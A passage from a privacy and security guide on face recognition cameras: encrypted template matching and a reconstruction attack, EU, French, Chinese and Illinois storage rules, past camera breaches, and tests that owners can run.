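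Homomorphic encryption also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. De Micheli and colleagues assume the server follows the procedure. A dishonest server could return a false result, and the door could not detect it.

### What encrypted matching costs

De Micheli and colleagues' system took 7.1 seconds to compare one face with 44,228 enrolled faces on a server's main processor. A single graphics processor took about 3 seconds for 65,536 faces, and eight took 0.22 seconds for 524,288. The graphics processor times exclude encrypting the new template and sending it over the network.

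The demands on the camera are harder to meet. It has to generate 44 special keys of about 30 megabytes each, or 1.3 gigabytes in total, which would overwhelm a cheap doorbell. An encrypted template takes up about 5 megabytes, compared with 2 kilobytes for a plain one. If the 100 street cameras in the earlier example each sent 10,000 encrypted templates a day, the total would be

100 × 10,000 × 5 megabytes = 5 terabytes a day

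That is more than the 4.3 terabytes needed to stream all their video.

Encrypting only the gallery takes less computation. *IDFace* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2025) searched a million encrypted templates in 0.126 seconds on a desktop processor, compared with 0.063 seconds without encryption. An older homomorphic method took 49 seconds on the same machine.

IDFace is fast because it rounds the numbers in each template. In an enrolled template, it changes the 341 numbers with the largest absolute values, out of 512, to 1 or −1 and sets the rest to 0. In its fastest setting, it keeps only 63 numbers from the new template. The server can then replace multiplication with addition and subtraction, which take much less computation on encrypted data. Rounding loses some accuracy. With the threshold set so that 1% of searches for people outside the gallery returned a match, IDFace found 95.2% of enrolled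 people in a hard test set, down from 96.4%. A slower setting, which took 0.75 seconds, found 95.9%.

IDFace keeps the encrypted gallery on a matching server, and a separate key server decrypts only the scores. This protects the people in the gallery if someone steals it. However, the matching server can read every new template, so passers-by aren't protected from whoever runs it.

### Recovering a template from yes-or-no answers

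Even when encryption works perfectly, an attacker can reconstruct a template from the system's authentication results. Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2026) showed how to do this in *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results*, using a system that reveals only whether a template matched.

If a template had only two numbers, Ana's would be a hidden point on a flat map. The system accepts any template within a fixed distance of hers, so the accepted templates form a circle around it. The attacker tries different faces until one falls inside the circle, then moves outwards in some direction and narrows down the edge, where "yes" turns into "no". Three such points are enough to calculate the centre, which is Ana's template. With 512 numbers, the attacker needs 513 points.

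If f is the false match rate and each edge point takes P attempts to locate, the expected total is

1/f + P × 513

With a false match rate of one in 1,000 and 20 attempts per point, the attack takes 1,000 + 10,260, or 11,260 attempts. The system accepted faces reconstructed from the recovered templates more than 98% of the time. If a system reveals the exact similarity score, the attacker needs only about 512 attempts.

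The attacker has to feed made-up templates straight into the system, for example by taking over the door's electronics. Showing photographs to the camera wouldn't work. The operator can also limit attempts to, say, ten a day, so that 11,260 attempts would take about three years. This limit is practical at an office door, but not on a street camera that normally checks 10,000 faces a day. An intruder who controlled that camera could make 11,260 attempts in little more than a day without increasing its traffic.

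### Secure multi-party computation

Secure multi-party computation avoids a single key by splitting each template among several servers. To split the number 42 between two servers, for example, the camera could send a random number, 917, to one and 125 to the other. The two shares add up to 1,042, and the servers keep only the last three digits, which gives 42. Either share alone could come from any number from 0 to 999. The servers calculate the similarity score on their shares and combine only the result.

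This differs from giving each server part of the template. When Han and colleagues simulated an attack by reconstructing faces from less than 30% of a template's numbers, about a third of the faces still passed a check by another recognition model. A buyer whose supplier says it "splits" templates should ask which method it uses.

The protection fails if the servers' operators combine their shares, so two servers rented by the same supplier do little to protect templates from that supplier or from a court order addressed to it. Two organisations with different interests, such as a tenants' association and a landlord, would be better operators.

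The servers generally have to exchange messages during each comparison, so the delay depends on the connection between them. De Micheli and colleagues describe many earlier designs as slow and requiring a lot of communication, and chose homomorphic encryption partly because it needs only one exchange between camera and server. *CryptoMask* (2023) combines homomorphic encryption with multi-party computation. *Large-Scale MPC* (2024) extends multi-party computation to checks among millions of people, but it works with irises, whose templates are usually strings of ones and zeros. Face templates contain more varied numbers and need different arithmetic, so a buyer should ask for timings measured on faces. Accuracy should barely change, apart from any effect of rounding.

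### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a processor that the rest of the computer can't read. Ring's cloud uses one to hold video keys. For face recognition, the camera encrypts the template so that only the enclave can decrypt it. The enclave then compares the decrypted template with the gallery and returns the result. *Privacy-Preserving Iris Recognition* (2026) notes that an enclave matches unencrypted data, whereas homomorphic encryption keeps the data encrypted throughout. Using an enclave therefore doesn't change accuracy, and it avoids the heavy arithmetic of homomorphic encryption.

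Before sending anything, the camera can check what software the enclave is running. As *SeSeMI* (2024) explains, the processor produces a short code calculated from that software, and an outsider can calculate the same code independently and compare them. A match shows that the software is the expected version, but outsiders can check whether that version is harmless only if the supplier publishes it.

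World ID, a project that checks whether online users are real and unique people, has drafted a design of this kind. According to *BioBind* (2026), the enclave receives the raw face, and users have to trust the supplier of the closed matching software to produce correct results. The cloud company can't read the face if the enclave works as intended, but it can switch the service off.

In 2018 researchers published Foreshadow, an attack that extracted secret keys from Intel's enclaves. Chip makers fix such flaws when they learn of them, but an attacker who had already used one to copy face templates would still have the copies.

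### What the answer gives away

None of these protections hides what a match reveals. The result that Ana's door decrypts shows that she was at the street entrance at 18:42. If the system logs each match, the landlord can reconstruct her evenings without seeing a template. The server has less information, but it can still record that somebody arrived at that door at 18:42.

The landlord can reduce this by asking only how many enrolled people matched, rather than which one. De Micheli and colleagues' system can report either, and the number is enough to open a door.

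The size of the gallery matters, though, because if it contains only one person, a "yes" from a camera shows the police where that person is. By sending the same encrypted query to 100 cameras, the police can search for that person across all of them. Encryption can stop the server's operator from learning who the person is, but the police hold the key and can track the person just as they could without encryption.

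### Which protection to choose

In a home, the simplest choice is to keep the templates in the doorbell or hub, where they don't have to be matched in encrypted form. A family that wants a backup can encrypt it end to end, which fits European regulators' preference that users hold the keys. Homomorphic encryption would make sense only if the supplier insisted on matching in its cloud, and its keys would be hard to generate on most doorbells.

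At an office door where staff tap a fob first, the template is best stored on the fob or the employee's phone. If the employer needs a central gallery, it can apply a keyed transformation to each template and keep that person's secret on their fob. A thief would then need both the gallery and the fob, and the employer could replace a lost fob's secret and the matching template. Homomorphic encryption is also fast enough for a single comparison. In *CipherFace* (2025), encrypting, comparing and decrypting took about 38 milliseconds out of a total of 1.6 seconds, too little for anyone at the door to notice. Whichever method the employer uses, the system should return only yes or no and limit the number of attempts.

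A city watchlist is the hardest case because it puts both listed people and passers-by at risk. Encrypting everything would mean sending terabytes a day and giving 100 exposed cameras a key to the list. It would be better to encrypt only the list, as IDFace does, and match faces on neighbourhood nodes that delete each passer-by's template straight after the search. A separate organisation should run the key server. A thief who stole a node then couldn't read the list. They also couldn't use the node to check whether a neighbour was on the list, as long as the key server refused to answer the stolen machine.

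The key server could also reject searches that a court hasn't approved. But the templates of passers-by are still readable on the nodes, so a police force that controls the nodes' software could load an unencrypted list and search without the key server. To prevent that, the city needs someone other than the police to control that software.

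## Check where the law lets templates be stored

Whether an operator may store a template can also depend on who holds it or the key to it. European regulators look at how much control the scanned person keeps. China's rules require face data to stay in the device unless an exception applies. Courts applying the Illinois biometric act look at whether the defendant controls the data. A camera that stores its own gallery can satisfy one of these rules and break another.

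### Four ways to store a passenger's template

In February 2024 France's data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) whether airports and airlines could use face recognition to speed passengers through security, bag drop, boarding and lounges. The EDPB's *Opinion 11/2024 on the use of facial recognition* (2024) compares four designs. In all four, passengers volunteer and stop at a camera pod. The designs differ mainly in who holds the template and who can decrypt it.

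| Where the template is | What the passenger controls | Comparison | EDPB's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The passenger's phone | The template | One-to-one | Compatible in principle, with safeguards |
| The airport's database, with the key on the passenger's phone | The key | One-to-one | Compatible in principle, with safeguards and a justified storage period |
| The airport's database, with keys held by the airport | Whether to enrol for each flight | One-to-many | Incompatible |
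| The cloud, with keys held by the airline or its provider | Whether to enrol | One-to-many | Incompatible |

Suppose Ana enrols for a flight and the template stays on her phone. The airport keeps no copy after enrolment. At the checkpoint she shows a QR code containing the template, and the pod compares it with her face and then deletes the data. The EDPB accepts this design in principle because a breach would affect fewer people, nobody can use the template unless she takes part, and she can delete it at any time. In the EDPB's example, only the airport can decrypt the QR code, so Ana's control comes from holding the template.

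The airport can instead store encrypted templates in its own database, while each passenger's phone holds the key to their template. The pod uses a reference number to fetch Ana's encrypted template and decrypts it with the key from her QR code. The EDPB accepted this in principle too, because a thief who stole the database would still need the passengers' keys. But it questioned the proposed storage period, typically a year after the passenger's last flight, because nobody had explained why the airport needed the data for so long. It recommended the shortest possible period and letting passengers set their own.

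An airport that holds the keys itself can recognise Ana without a QR code, by searching the templates of everyone due to fly over several days. The EDPB rejected a design of this kind, even though it split identities, templates and flight details among three databases with different keys and typically deleted the data after 48 hours. A breach could expose large numbers of people who cannot change their faces, and Ana would depend entirely on the airport's choices. The 48-hour limit reduced the risk, but the airport could later change it. Templates on phones, or ordinary document checks, would achieve a similar result with less intrusion. The EDPB called the benefit, a slight gain in speed and convenience, "relatively minor".

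Cloud storage under the airline's control failed for the same reasons and others. The search could cover all the airline's customers, and the airline could keep a template for as long as the customer had an account. More organisations might gain access, including some outside Europe.

Better security would solve only part of the problem. The EDPB found that both rejected designs would breach the GDPR's security rules if the operator took only the measures described, so stronger measures might satisfy those rules. But it also found that neither design can be compatible with Article 25, which requires operators to build data protection into a system from the start. Encrypted matching, which keeps templates unreadable during a search, would therefore probably not be enough to make a gallery under the operator's control lawful.

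Version 1.1 of the opinion is the one to quote, because the first version, read literally, means that the benefit outweighs the harm in the two rejected designs. The EDPB corrected this wording error five days later, according to the version history in the Italian text, *Parere 11/2024 sull'uso del riconoscimento facciale* (2024).

### What the opinion leaves open

The EDPB did not decide whether airports have a legal basis for scanning faces. The French authority had assumed that passengers would consent, and the EDPB did not examine whether that consent would be valid. It did say, in general remarks on consent, that people who refuse must not face significantly longer delays. An airport could therefore choose an acceptable storage design and still break the law.

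Even the two accepted designs are lawful only if the operator can show that no less intrusive method would work as well. The EDPB considers a face check excessive at a checkpoint where nobody has to show an identity document, no matter where the template is stored. The opinion does not cover border control, police use, children or airport staff, and national law may be stricter.

Italy's regulator relied on the opinion in September 2025, when it provisionally stopped face recognition at Milan's Linate airport. Garante Privacy (2025) found that the airport operator had sole control of the passengers' biometric data, which put the system in the category the EDPB had rejected. The regulator also found that the privacy notice inaccurately stated that the templates of people who enrolled through the app stayed only on their phones. There were too few safeguards to prevent the system from scanning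 passengers who had not signed up, according to Reuters' *Italy privacy watchdog halts facial recognition at Milan airport* (2025).

The operator, SEA Milan Airports, replied that the opinion is not binding and that the service was voluntary. Both points are fair, but neither prevented the suspension. An operator elsewhere in the EU can argue that its system differs from the rejected designs, but would be unwise to ignore the opinion.

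### An apartment or office door

The EDPB considered a different purpose and a different group of people, so its reasoning applies to Ana's front door only with caution. The most common mistake would be to assume that every "on-device" system matches the design the EDPB accepted. In that design, the device belongs to the person whose face it recognises, whereas a door camera belongs to the landlord. A gallery stored in the camera is therefore more like the airport's own database than a template on Ana's phone.

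The camera holds fewer templates than that database, 300 instead of thousands, and it may have no connection to other systems. These differences reduce the damage from a breach but give residents no more control over their templates. A landlord who wants to stay close to the accepted designs can put each template on the resident's phone or fob, or store the templates centrally with a separate key on each fob.

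The landlord may also find it harder than an airport to show that face recognition is necessary. An airport can argue that a pod works faster than an employee comparing a passport with a boarding pass, but a fob already opens a door in about a second without any face data. The landlord could reply that face recognition is a security measure, because people lend, lose and copy fobs. The EDPB considered only the flow of passengers, so its opinion does not settle how strong the security argument is.

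Offices have more specific guidance in France. In January 2019 the French regulator, the CNIL, adopted binding rules on biometric access at work. They sort storage into three types, as Netter (2019) explains in *Règlement biométrie au travail*:

- a template on something the employee carries, such as a badge
- a template in the employer's database that only the employee's secret can unlock, such as a PIN or a key on a portable device
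- a template in a database that the employer can read without the employee

Employers must choose the least intrusive type of template storage that suits the workplace and document their reasons. Netter thinks a badge would be enough in the overwhelming majority of cases. In the best version, the badge itself compares the face with the stored template and sends the employer only a yes or no, so the template stays on the badge the employee holds. The CNIL's examples of justified central storage are places where carrying a badge could compromise hygiene, such as an operating theatre, a food production line or a microprocessor clean room.

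Before choosing a type of storage, the employer must show why badges or passwords are not secure enough. Proskauer's *French DPA issues robust model regulation for biometric access controls* mentions valuables and confidential materials among the things that might justify biometrics. The employer must also carry out an impact assessment, provide a fallback for people the system cannot recognise, and delete each person's template as soon as they leave the job. It may not keep the original photograph.

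The French rules are a little more flexible than the airport opinion because they allow, in narrow circumstances, a database that the employer can read. The difference is mostly due to purpose, since preventing contamination in an operating theatre is a stronger reason than shortening a queue. Netter still considers both kinds of central database so dangerous that the CNIL should approve each one in advance. With an impact assessment, the employer makes that judgment and may underestimate the risk.

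The French rules define a template as the product of an algorithm that makes it impossible to reconstruct the original feature. Netter already doubted in 2019 that reconstruction was impossible, and later attacks have reconstructed recognisable faces from templates. Employers should not use the definition as a reason to relax their security. The French scheme also does not cover Ana's block, because she is a tenant and not the landlord's employee.

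### China's rule on keeping face data in the device

China regulates where face data is physically stored more directly. Under Article 8 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025), in force since 1 June 2025, face data "shall be stored within facial recognition devices" and must not leave them over the internet. The measures define these devices as terminals that use face recognition to tell people apart. A door camera fits the definition even if the landlord owns it and holds all the keys. China's rule therefore favors storage on such a camera, a design that European regulators would view with suspicion.

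The rule is less clear for fog nodes. A server in the basement that receives templates over a private cable sends nothing over the internet, but it may not count as a terminal device. An operator can avoid the question by doing the matching in the camera and sending the server only the result.

Article 8 allows the data to leave the device only if another law or administrative regulation permits it or the person gives separate consent. Consent must be voluntary and informed, people can withdraw it, and a parent or guardian must give it for a child under 14. A cloud service can therefore operate lawfully if its customers agree specifically to face processing. The data of a passer-by who hasn't consented must stay on the device unless another law or regulation permits the transfer.

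The measures also do not cover face recognition research and algorithm training within mainland China. The translation's introduction calls this a loophole that allows apparently unrestricted use for those purposes. A supplier might try to label images from its customers' cameras as training data, but the exemption applies only to the training, not to the original scan at the door.

Under another article, the authorities encourage operators to verify people through state services such as the national population database, so that fewer private companies build up their own collections. This conflicts with local storage, because a face check against a national database would ordinarily require data to leave the camera. Such checks could reduce the risk of a leak from a landlord's system but also give the state a record of each check.

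Other provisions apply wherever the data is stored. Operators may not keep it longer than necessary. They also may not make face recognition the only way to verify someone if another method would achieve the same purpose, a rule that would protect a tenant who prefers a fob. An operator that stores the face data of 100,000 people must register with the authorities within 30 working days. The measures do not apply in Hong Kong, so they do not restrict its police camera network.

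### When a supplier possesses the data

In Illinois, where a template is stored can determine whether the supplier has any duties. The state's biometric act applies its retention rule to companies "in possession of" biometric data and its consent rule to companies that collect it. Suppliers argue that they neither possess nor collect the data when a customer's own device makes and stores the template.

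The Appellate Court of Illinois accepted this argument in *Barnett v. Apple Inc* (2022). Three people had sued over Apple's Face ID and Touch ID, which recognise a user's face or fingerprint. They argued that Apple possessed the data because its software collected and analysed it. The court replied that this confused the product with the company. Users chose to turn the features on and could turn them off and delete the data, and the plaintiffs had not claimed that Apple kept a copy on its servers.

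A federal trial court had ruled the other way a year earlier in *Hazlitt v. Apple*, a case about the Photos app, which groups pictures by face. The plaintiffs said that users could neither delete the face data nor disable the feature, and that only Apple could access the data. UB Greensfelder's *Illinois federal court rules Apple may be in possession of biometric data* adds that Apple allegedly decided what data the device saved and for how long. The judge let the possession claim proceed, although the data had never left the users' devices.

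In *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America* (full ruling on FindLaw), decided on 7 August 2026, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois and two neighbouring states, agreed with *Barnett*. The case concerned Samsung's Gallery app, which also groups photographs by face. The court drew on a 2024 decision in favour of Microsoft. The table lists the claims about control in all four cases.

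| Case | The user's control | The company's control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hazlitt v. Apple* (2021) | Could not access or delete the data, or turn off the feature | Only Apple could access the data | Possession claim proceeded |
| *Barnett v. Apple* (2022) | Could delete the data and turn off the features | Apple owned the software | Dismissed |
| *Bhavilai v. Microsoft* (2024) | Depended on Microsoft for access to the software | Microsoft designed, licensed or updated the software | Dismissed |
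| *G.T. v. Samsung* (2026) | Could not turn off the feature | Samsung had "complete and exclusive control", but the plaintiffs gave no facts showing access to the data | Dismissed |

Users could not turn the feature off in either *Hazlitt* or *G.T.*, so that did not decide the outcome. The Samsung plaintiffs made no factual claim that the company could access, modify or use the face data, or that the data had gone anywhere else. They pointed out that users could back up photographs to Samsung's cloud, but the court would not assume that the templates went with them. A line in Samsung's privacy policy saying that the company "may collect" biometrics did not help them either. The facts explain only part of the difference in outcome. The Samsung plaintiffs described control in almost the same words as the *Hazlitt* plaintiffs, but the Seventh Circuit found the reasoning in *Barnett* and *Bhavilai*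 closer to the statute.

The court compared Samsung to the seller of a camera lucida, a prism that helps an artist trace a face onto paper. The artist keeps the portraits, and the seller has no control over them. The same distinction between supplying a tool and using it helped two staffing agencies this year. Seyfarth Shaw's *Consumer Counterpoint Quick Take* reports that another Illinois appeals court cleared them because they had assisted with a biometric time clock but had not acquired or controlled the data.

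*G.T.* binds only federal courts in the Seventh Circuit. The judges were predicting how the Illinois Supreme Court would interpret the act, and that court could disagree. They also assumed, without deciding, that the act covers face templates made from photographs. Mayer Brown's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Does Not Reach Biometric Data That Remains* (2026) warns that a company will probably need a different defence if it receives the data or can access it, so the ruling would be of little use to a supplier that stores face profiles in its cloud, as Ring does.

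These rulings may make a householder's position worse. If the user of a device is the one who captures a face, a court could hold a householder responsible for capturing a courier's face with a doorbell, even if it cleared the doorbell's maker. None of the four cases decided this, because the named plaintiffs were suing over devices they used themselves.

### Location, keys and software

The three ways of judging control give different answers for the same door.

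| Where Ana's template is | Who physically has it | Who can decrypt it | Who can change the software that reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her phone | Ana | Her phone, and the door during a check | The phone's maker and the door's supplier |
| The landlord's server, with the key on her fob | The landlord | The door, when she taps the fob | The door's supplier |
| A door camera without a network connection | The landlord | The camera | Someone who visits the camera |
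| A door camera with remote updates | The landlord | The camera | The supplier, from anywhere |
| The supplier's cloud | The supplier | The supplier | The supplier |

Physical location is the easiest of the three for an inspector to check, and China's rule is based on it. But knowing where data is stored reveals little about who can use it. A landlord has full access to a camera in the lobby, and a supplier may be able to sign in to it from another country.

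Who controls the encryption keys is a better guide to who can read stored templates, and it also distinguishes the airport databases that the EDPB accepted from those it rejected. Controlling the keys gives less protection during matching, because the pod or door normally has a readable template and whoever writes its software could make it keep a copy. The EDPB tried to prevent this by requiring matching pods to delete templates and keep no logs of them.

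Control of the software gives a company the most power, since new software can undo promises about both where data is stored and who holds the keys. *Hazlitt* came close to treating this control as possession. That legal test would be very broad, because almost every maker of a phone, computer or camera can change its software, and all of them might need written releases from people whose data they never receive. The Seventh Circuit avoided that result by requiring control of the data itself.

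### A local camera that accepts remote updates

Suppose Ana's landlord installs the camera in the fourth row of the table. It stores all 300 templates in encrypted memory, keeps the key on its chip, and sends no face data out of the building. But the supplier can install new software over the internet that would send all the templates to the supplier's servers.

China's storage rule appears to allow this camera, because the device receives updates but keeps the face data on it. The operator would break the rule only when an update made the camera send the data out without consent or another legal ground, and by then the residents would already have lost control of their templates.

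Under the EDPB's reasoning, the landlord has a problem even without remote updates, because the residents hold neither their templates nor the keys. The remote connection makes the problem worse. For the central database it accepted, the EDPB wanted the database and the matching pods kept off the internet, with technicians installing patches inside the airport. It allows other safeguards that give the same protection, so remote updates are not automatically unlawful, but the landlord would have to show that its safeguards are equally safe.

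In Illinois, the landlord almost certainly possesses the data, since the landlord enrols and removes residents. Whether the supplier also possesses it is harder to predict. The supplier can rely on *Bhavilai*, where the judge held that controlling software is different from controlling data, even though the plaintiff's claim covered software updates. A resident could answer that the court in *G.T.* faulted the plaintiffs for not alleging an "ability to access, modify, or use" face data, and a supplier can have that ability without ever using it. The comparison with a camera lucida is also weak here, because the seller of a prism cannot alter it after the sale.

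The power to send updates is probably not enough on its own in the Seventh Circuit. If it were, *G.T.* would be hard to defend, since phones also receive updates. A supplier whose support staff can already view, copy or delete the gallery remotely is much more exposed. A case on appeal falls between these two situations. *Hyundai Data Sharing Lawsuit Dismissed* describes a driver's suit over a camera that monitors drivers. She claimed that the data stayed in the car but that a dealer could retrieve it through a physical link. She lost, and *Hyundai Biometric Privacy Case Meets Skeptical Seventh Circuit* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that the judges questioned her lawyer sharply at the appeal hearing in February 2026. A supplier of door cameras should check how that appeal ended.

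Refusing all updates would be a poor solution because a camera with a known security flaw endangers everyone in its gallery. Installing updates on site is safer but slower. At half an hour per door, a landlord with 60 doors would need 30 hours of a technician's time for every patch. As a compromise, the landlord could buy a camera that downloads updates but installs them only after the landlord approves, and whose support tools cannot read the gallery. However, few landlords could tell from an update what it does.

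Storing the templates on residents' fobs would bring the design closer to the one the EDPB prefers, and a thief who stole the camera would find no templates stored in it. This would protect less against a harmful update, because the camera would still read a template each time someone taps in, and altered software could copy most of the 300 within a day or two.

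## Test whether a system keeps its privacy promises

Any operator can run simple tests on a camera, and a large buyer can put the supplier's promises into a contract, though few landlords can tell what a software update will do. The four past failures below show what to test for. Storing video on the customer's premises would not have fully prevented any of them, because they also depended on who could sign in and what else the camera sent.

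### Staff who could watch any video

In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission charged Ring with allowing any employee or contractor to watch customers' private videos. According to the complaint, which Good Morning America quotes, Ring did nothing before July 2017 to stop employees downloading or sharing them. One employee viewed thousands of recordings from cameras belonging to at least 81 women. He looked for cameras that customers had given names such as "Master Bedroom", and continued for months until a colleague noticed. Ring later restricted access, but it could not determine how many other employees had done the same because it had not properly monitored who opened which video.

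The complaint also covers outside intruders, who guessed passwords or reused ones stolen from other websites and accessed the videos and profiles of about 55,000 US customers. Some intruders spoke through the cameras to insult children or threaten families.

Ring settled for $5.8 million, and the FTC has since sent customers more than $5.6 million in refunds. The settlement also required Ring to delete the videos and face templates it had obtained before 2018, along with anything it had derived from those videos. No court has tested the allegations. Ring (2023) denied breaking the law and said it had dealt with the problems well before the inquiry began.

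Storing the video at home or encrypting it end to end would have stopped the employee. Neither would have done much against an intruder with a customer's password, who could open whatever the customer could. A second login check, such as a code sent to the customer's phone, helps stop such intruders wherever the video is stored.

### One account that reached every camera

Verkada sells security cameras to organisations such as schools and hospitals. According to a complaint described by the FTC, a hacker gained access in March 2021 to more than 150,000 of its customers' live cameras, including some in psychiatric hospitals and women's health clinics. The hacker could also obtain audio recordings, street addresses and customers' Wi-Fi credentials.

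Verkada replied that the hacker had opened the cameras of only 97 of its 6,000 customers, according to SecurityWeek. Both figures can be right, since one counts the cameras the hacker could reach and the other counts the customers whose cameras the hacker opened. The number of cameras within reach matters more to a buyer, because it shows how much a single break-in put at risk.

The hacker got in through an administrator-level account, according to the legal news site Mondaq. Verkada's cameras stored footage on board and managed it through the cloud, so local storage did not keep the hacker out. The system would have been much harder to exploit if the supplier had had no standing access to customers' cameras. A buyer therefore needs to ask who can sign in to a camera remotely as well as where it stores its video.

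A stolen camera usually puts less at risk than a stolen central account. In September 2026 hackers examined a stolen street camera made by Flock, a US company known for its number-plate readers. A former Secret Service cybercrime expert said the incident did not appear to have compromised the company's wider cloud network, according to *Hackers took home a stolen Flock camera. What they found was massive* (Sinkewicz, 2026).

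### "Local" cameras that used the cloud

Anker's eufy brand sold cameras and doorbells as a system that kept video in the home. In November 2022 a security researcher published tests that cast doubt on this. In its reply, eufy Security admitted that it briefly stored small preview images for picture alerts on an Amazon cloud server. It apologised for not making this clear, but maintained that face recognition ran entirely on the customer's device. One customer answered that two cameras were still uploading pictures of faces, although picture alerts had never been on.

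According to the press release *Attorney General James Secures $450,000 from Companies Selling Home Security Cameras*, reproduced by Dissent (2025), New York's attorney general found more serious faults in home security cameras. Some video travelled without end-to-end encryption, and part of the connection had no encryption. Anyone with the web address of a live stream could watch it without logging in, and an outsider might have been able to work out the address. The three companies that distributed the cameras had not noticed these faults because they had no adequate process for testing their safeguards.

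The claim that face templates left customers' homes is unproven. The *Sloan v Anker Technology complaint* (2022) alleges that they did, or at least that the company uploaded biometric information to its servers. In January 2024 a federal judge allowed some of the claims to proceed, including some under the Illinois biometric act. But a judge has to treat the allegations as true at that stage, according to the summary in Midpage's *Sloan v. Anker Technology Corporation* (2024). The attorney general's findings concern video.

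These customers had already chosen a local system, but the alerts and remote viewing still sent pictures out. Those functions are separate from recognition, so a camera can recognise faces locally and still send pictures of them elsewhere.

### Weak passwords on 120,000 cameras

On 30 November 2025 South Korean police announced four arrests over the hacking of about 120,000 cameras in homes and businesses. According to Financial News' *120,000 Home and Business IP Cameras Hacked* (2025), police do not believe the suspects worked together. They are accused of using the cameras to produce sexually exploitative videos, some of which were for sale on an overseas website. The Independent's *South Korea police say 120,000 home cameras hacked for ‘sexploitation’ recordings* reports that the suspects exploited weaknesses such as simple passwords. One allegedly hacked 63,000 cameras and another 70,000.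 These figures total more than 120,000, so more than one suspect probably hacked some of the cameras.

A more recent operation left unusually good evidence because the person running it accidentally published the logs. IntelFusions' *One command exposed a 14,500 camera hijacking operation* (2026) describes how researchers at the security company Hunt.io used the logs to trace 14,530 Dahua cameras, mostly in Ukraine and Russia, that were hijacked in June and July 2026.

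| How the intruder got in | Cameras | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing passwords | 12,324 | 85% |
| A flaw that bypassed the login | 1,923 | 13% |
| The maker's relay service | 283 | 2% |

A relay service lets owners watch their cameras remotely without changing their router settings. Few of these break-ins went through a relay service, but Ukraine's national cybersecurity team has since reported further attacks through Dahua's, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Hijack Dahua IP Cameras in Ukraine Using P2P Access* (2026). eSecurity Planet's *Dahua Cameras Hijacked Through Cloud Access, Even Behind Firewalls* (2026) reports that a firewall did not prevent them. A landlord who believes a camera is cut off from the internet should check whether its remote viewing still works.

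Matching faces on the camera would not have prevented any of these break-ins, and might have exposed the galleries too. A unique password for each camera would have stopped most of them, and installing updates promptly would help against flaws the maker has already fixed. Anyone who doesn't need remote viewing can switch it off.

### Police access to home video

Police can also obtain footage after a householder has been told that it no longer exists. Nancy Guthrie, the mother of the American television presenter Savannah Guthrie, went missing from her home in Tucson, Arizona, on 1 February 2026. Someone had removed her Google Nest doorbell. The county sheriff said newer data had overwritten the video because she had no paid subscription. On 10 February the FBI released video from the doorbell showing a masked person at her door. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, said investigators had recovered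 it from "residual data located in backend systems".

Riddle and Liedtke (2026), in *Law enforcement thought Nancy Guthrie's smart camera was disconnected*, asked Google how this was possible and did not immediately get an answer. The likely explanation is that clips can stay on Google's servers after customers lose access to them. According to Tom's Guide, the doorbell saves about three hours of event video even without a subscription, so clips from customers who don't pay also reach Google's servers. When that period ends, the customer can no longer see a clip, but it may remain on a disk until other data overwrites it. Jim Jones, a digital forensics specialist, gave this general account in Michigan Public's *How the FBI might have gotten inaccessible camera footage* (2026). Stacey Higginbotham of Consumer Reports compared it to an email in the trash folder.

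Recoverable data does not last forever. *Nancy Guthrie case* (Moorman, 2026) reports that Patel complained in July that the FBI's late involvement may have kept investigators from getting more doorbell footage.

The case shows an advantage of cloud storage. If the doorbell had stored video only in its own memory, whoever took the doorbell would have taken the evidence too. A hub inside the house could have kept a second copy without sending readable video to Google, though a burglar might find the hub as well. Someone who fears a violent visitor has good reason to want a copy that the visitor can't remove.

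The same case matters to the courier because a "deleted" clip that Tom can no longer open may still exist, and police may be able to recover it. There is no public evidence that the FBI recovered any face profiles from Guthrie's doorbell.

How easily police can get such video depends on both the law and the supplier's terms. Michelle Dahl, who runs the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York privacy group, told Riddle and Liedtke that many agreements require a warrant or the owner's consent. But she said some give the company ownership of the footage, which lets it share the footage without telling the customer. She was speaking generally, not about Nest. Companies have also shared video in emergencies. In July 2022 Amazon told Senator Markey that Ring had given police recordings without the owner's consent 11 times that year, on the ground that someone was in danger.

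### Five tests and their limits

Anyone can run the first four tests below on their own camera, but the last usually requires the bargaining power of a landlord or city.

| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Read the terms | What the supplier promises and what it leaves out | Whether the supplier keeps the promise |
| Disconnect the internet | Whether recognition can work without the cloud | Whether face data leaves when the connection returns |
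| Record traffic during a known visit | Where the camera sends data, when and how much | What the encrypted data contains |
| Delete a face | Whether the app and later alerts forget the person | Whether copies remain on the supplier's servers |
| Request logs and an audit | Who opened the data, as far as the system recorded it | Access the logs miss, and anything that changes after the audit |

A buyer should check the terms for separate storage periods for video, face crops, templates and match records, and for what happens to each when the subscription ends. The terms should also state whether the supplier can add features or move processing without asking. Small details can matter too, such as the explanation in Google's privacy policy that a camera can capture video while offline, and that "you may not see a visual indicator" when it later sends the footage to Google's servers.

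It helps to cross out every promise that no test could prove false. In the eufy case, the judge dismissed consumer claims based on promises such as "your privacy is our priority", which he called "puffery", the legal term for praise too vague to be true or false (Inside Class Actions, 2024). But a customer can check a statement that face images never leave the house, and a court can enforce it.

### Disconnect the camera

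Tom can test whether recognition needs the cloud by unplugging his router from the internet, leaving his home Wi-Fi on, and having a friend whose face is enrolled ring the bell. If the doorbell or a hub shows the friend's name, recognition works without the cloud.

A missing alert on Tom's phone proves much less, because phone alerts normally travel through Apple's or Google's servers and fail without an internet connection even if the doorbell has recognised the friend. He should look for the name on the hub's own screen, or in an app that can connect over the home network. One eufy customer who blocked a camera from the internet found that the app would no longer show video stored at home, and eufy's support staff said the camera needed a connection to function. This showed that the product depended on the internet, but not where it recognised faces.

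The result is easier to read at the door to Ana's block, because the door either opens or doesn't. The landlord should run the test with both a resident and a stranger, while a porter is on duty. In the cheap two-board door system tested by Violettas and Mamatas, residents would get in as usual, but the board couldn't send the stranger's picture to Amazon.

Even a successful test shows only what the camera can do while it is offline. It might save the pictures and upload them when Tom plugs the router back in, so he also needs to record what the camera sends after the connection returns.

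### Record a known visit

Some home routers can record traffic. If Tom's can't, he can record it with a computer placed between the doorbell and the router. The recording shows the destination, time and size of each transmission, but encryption hides the rest.

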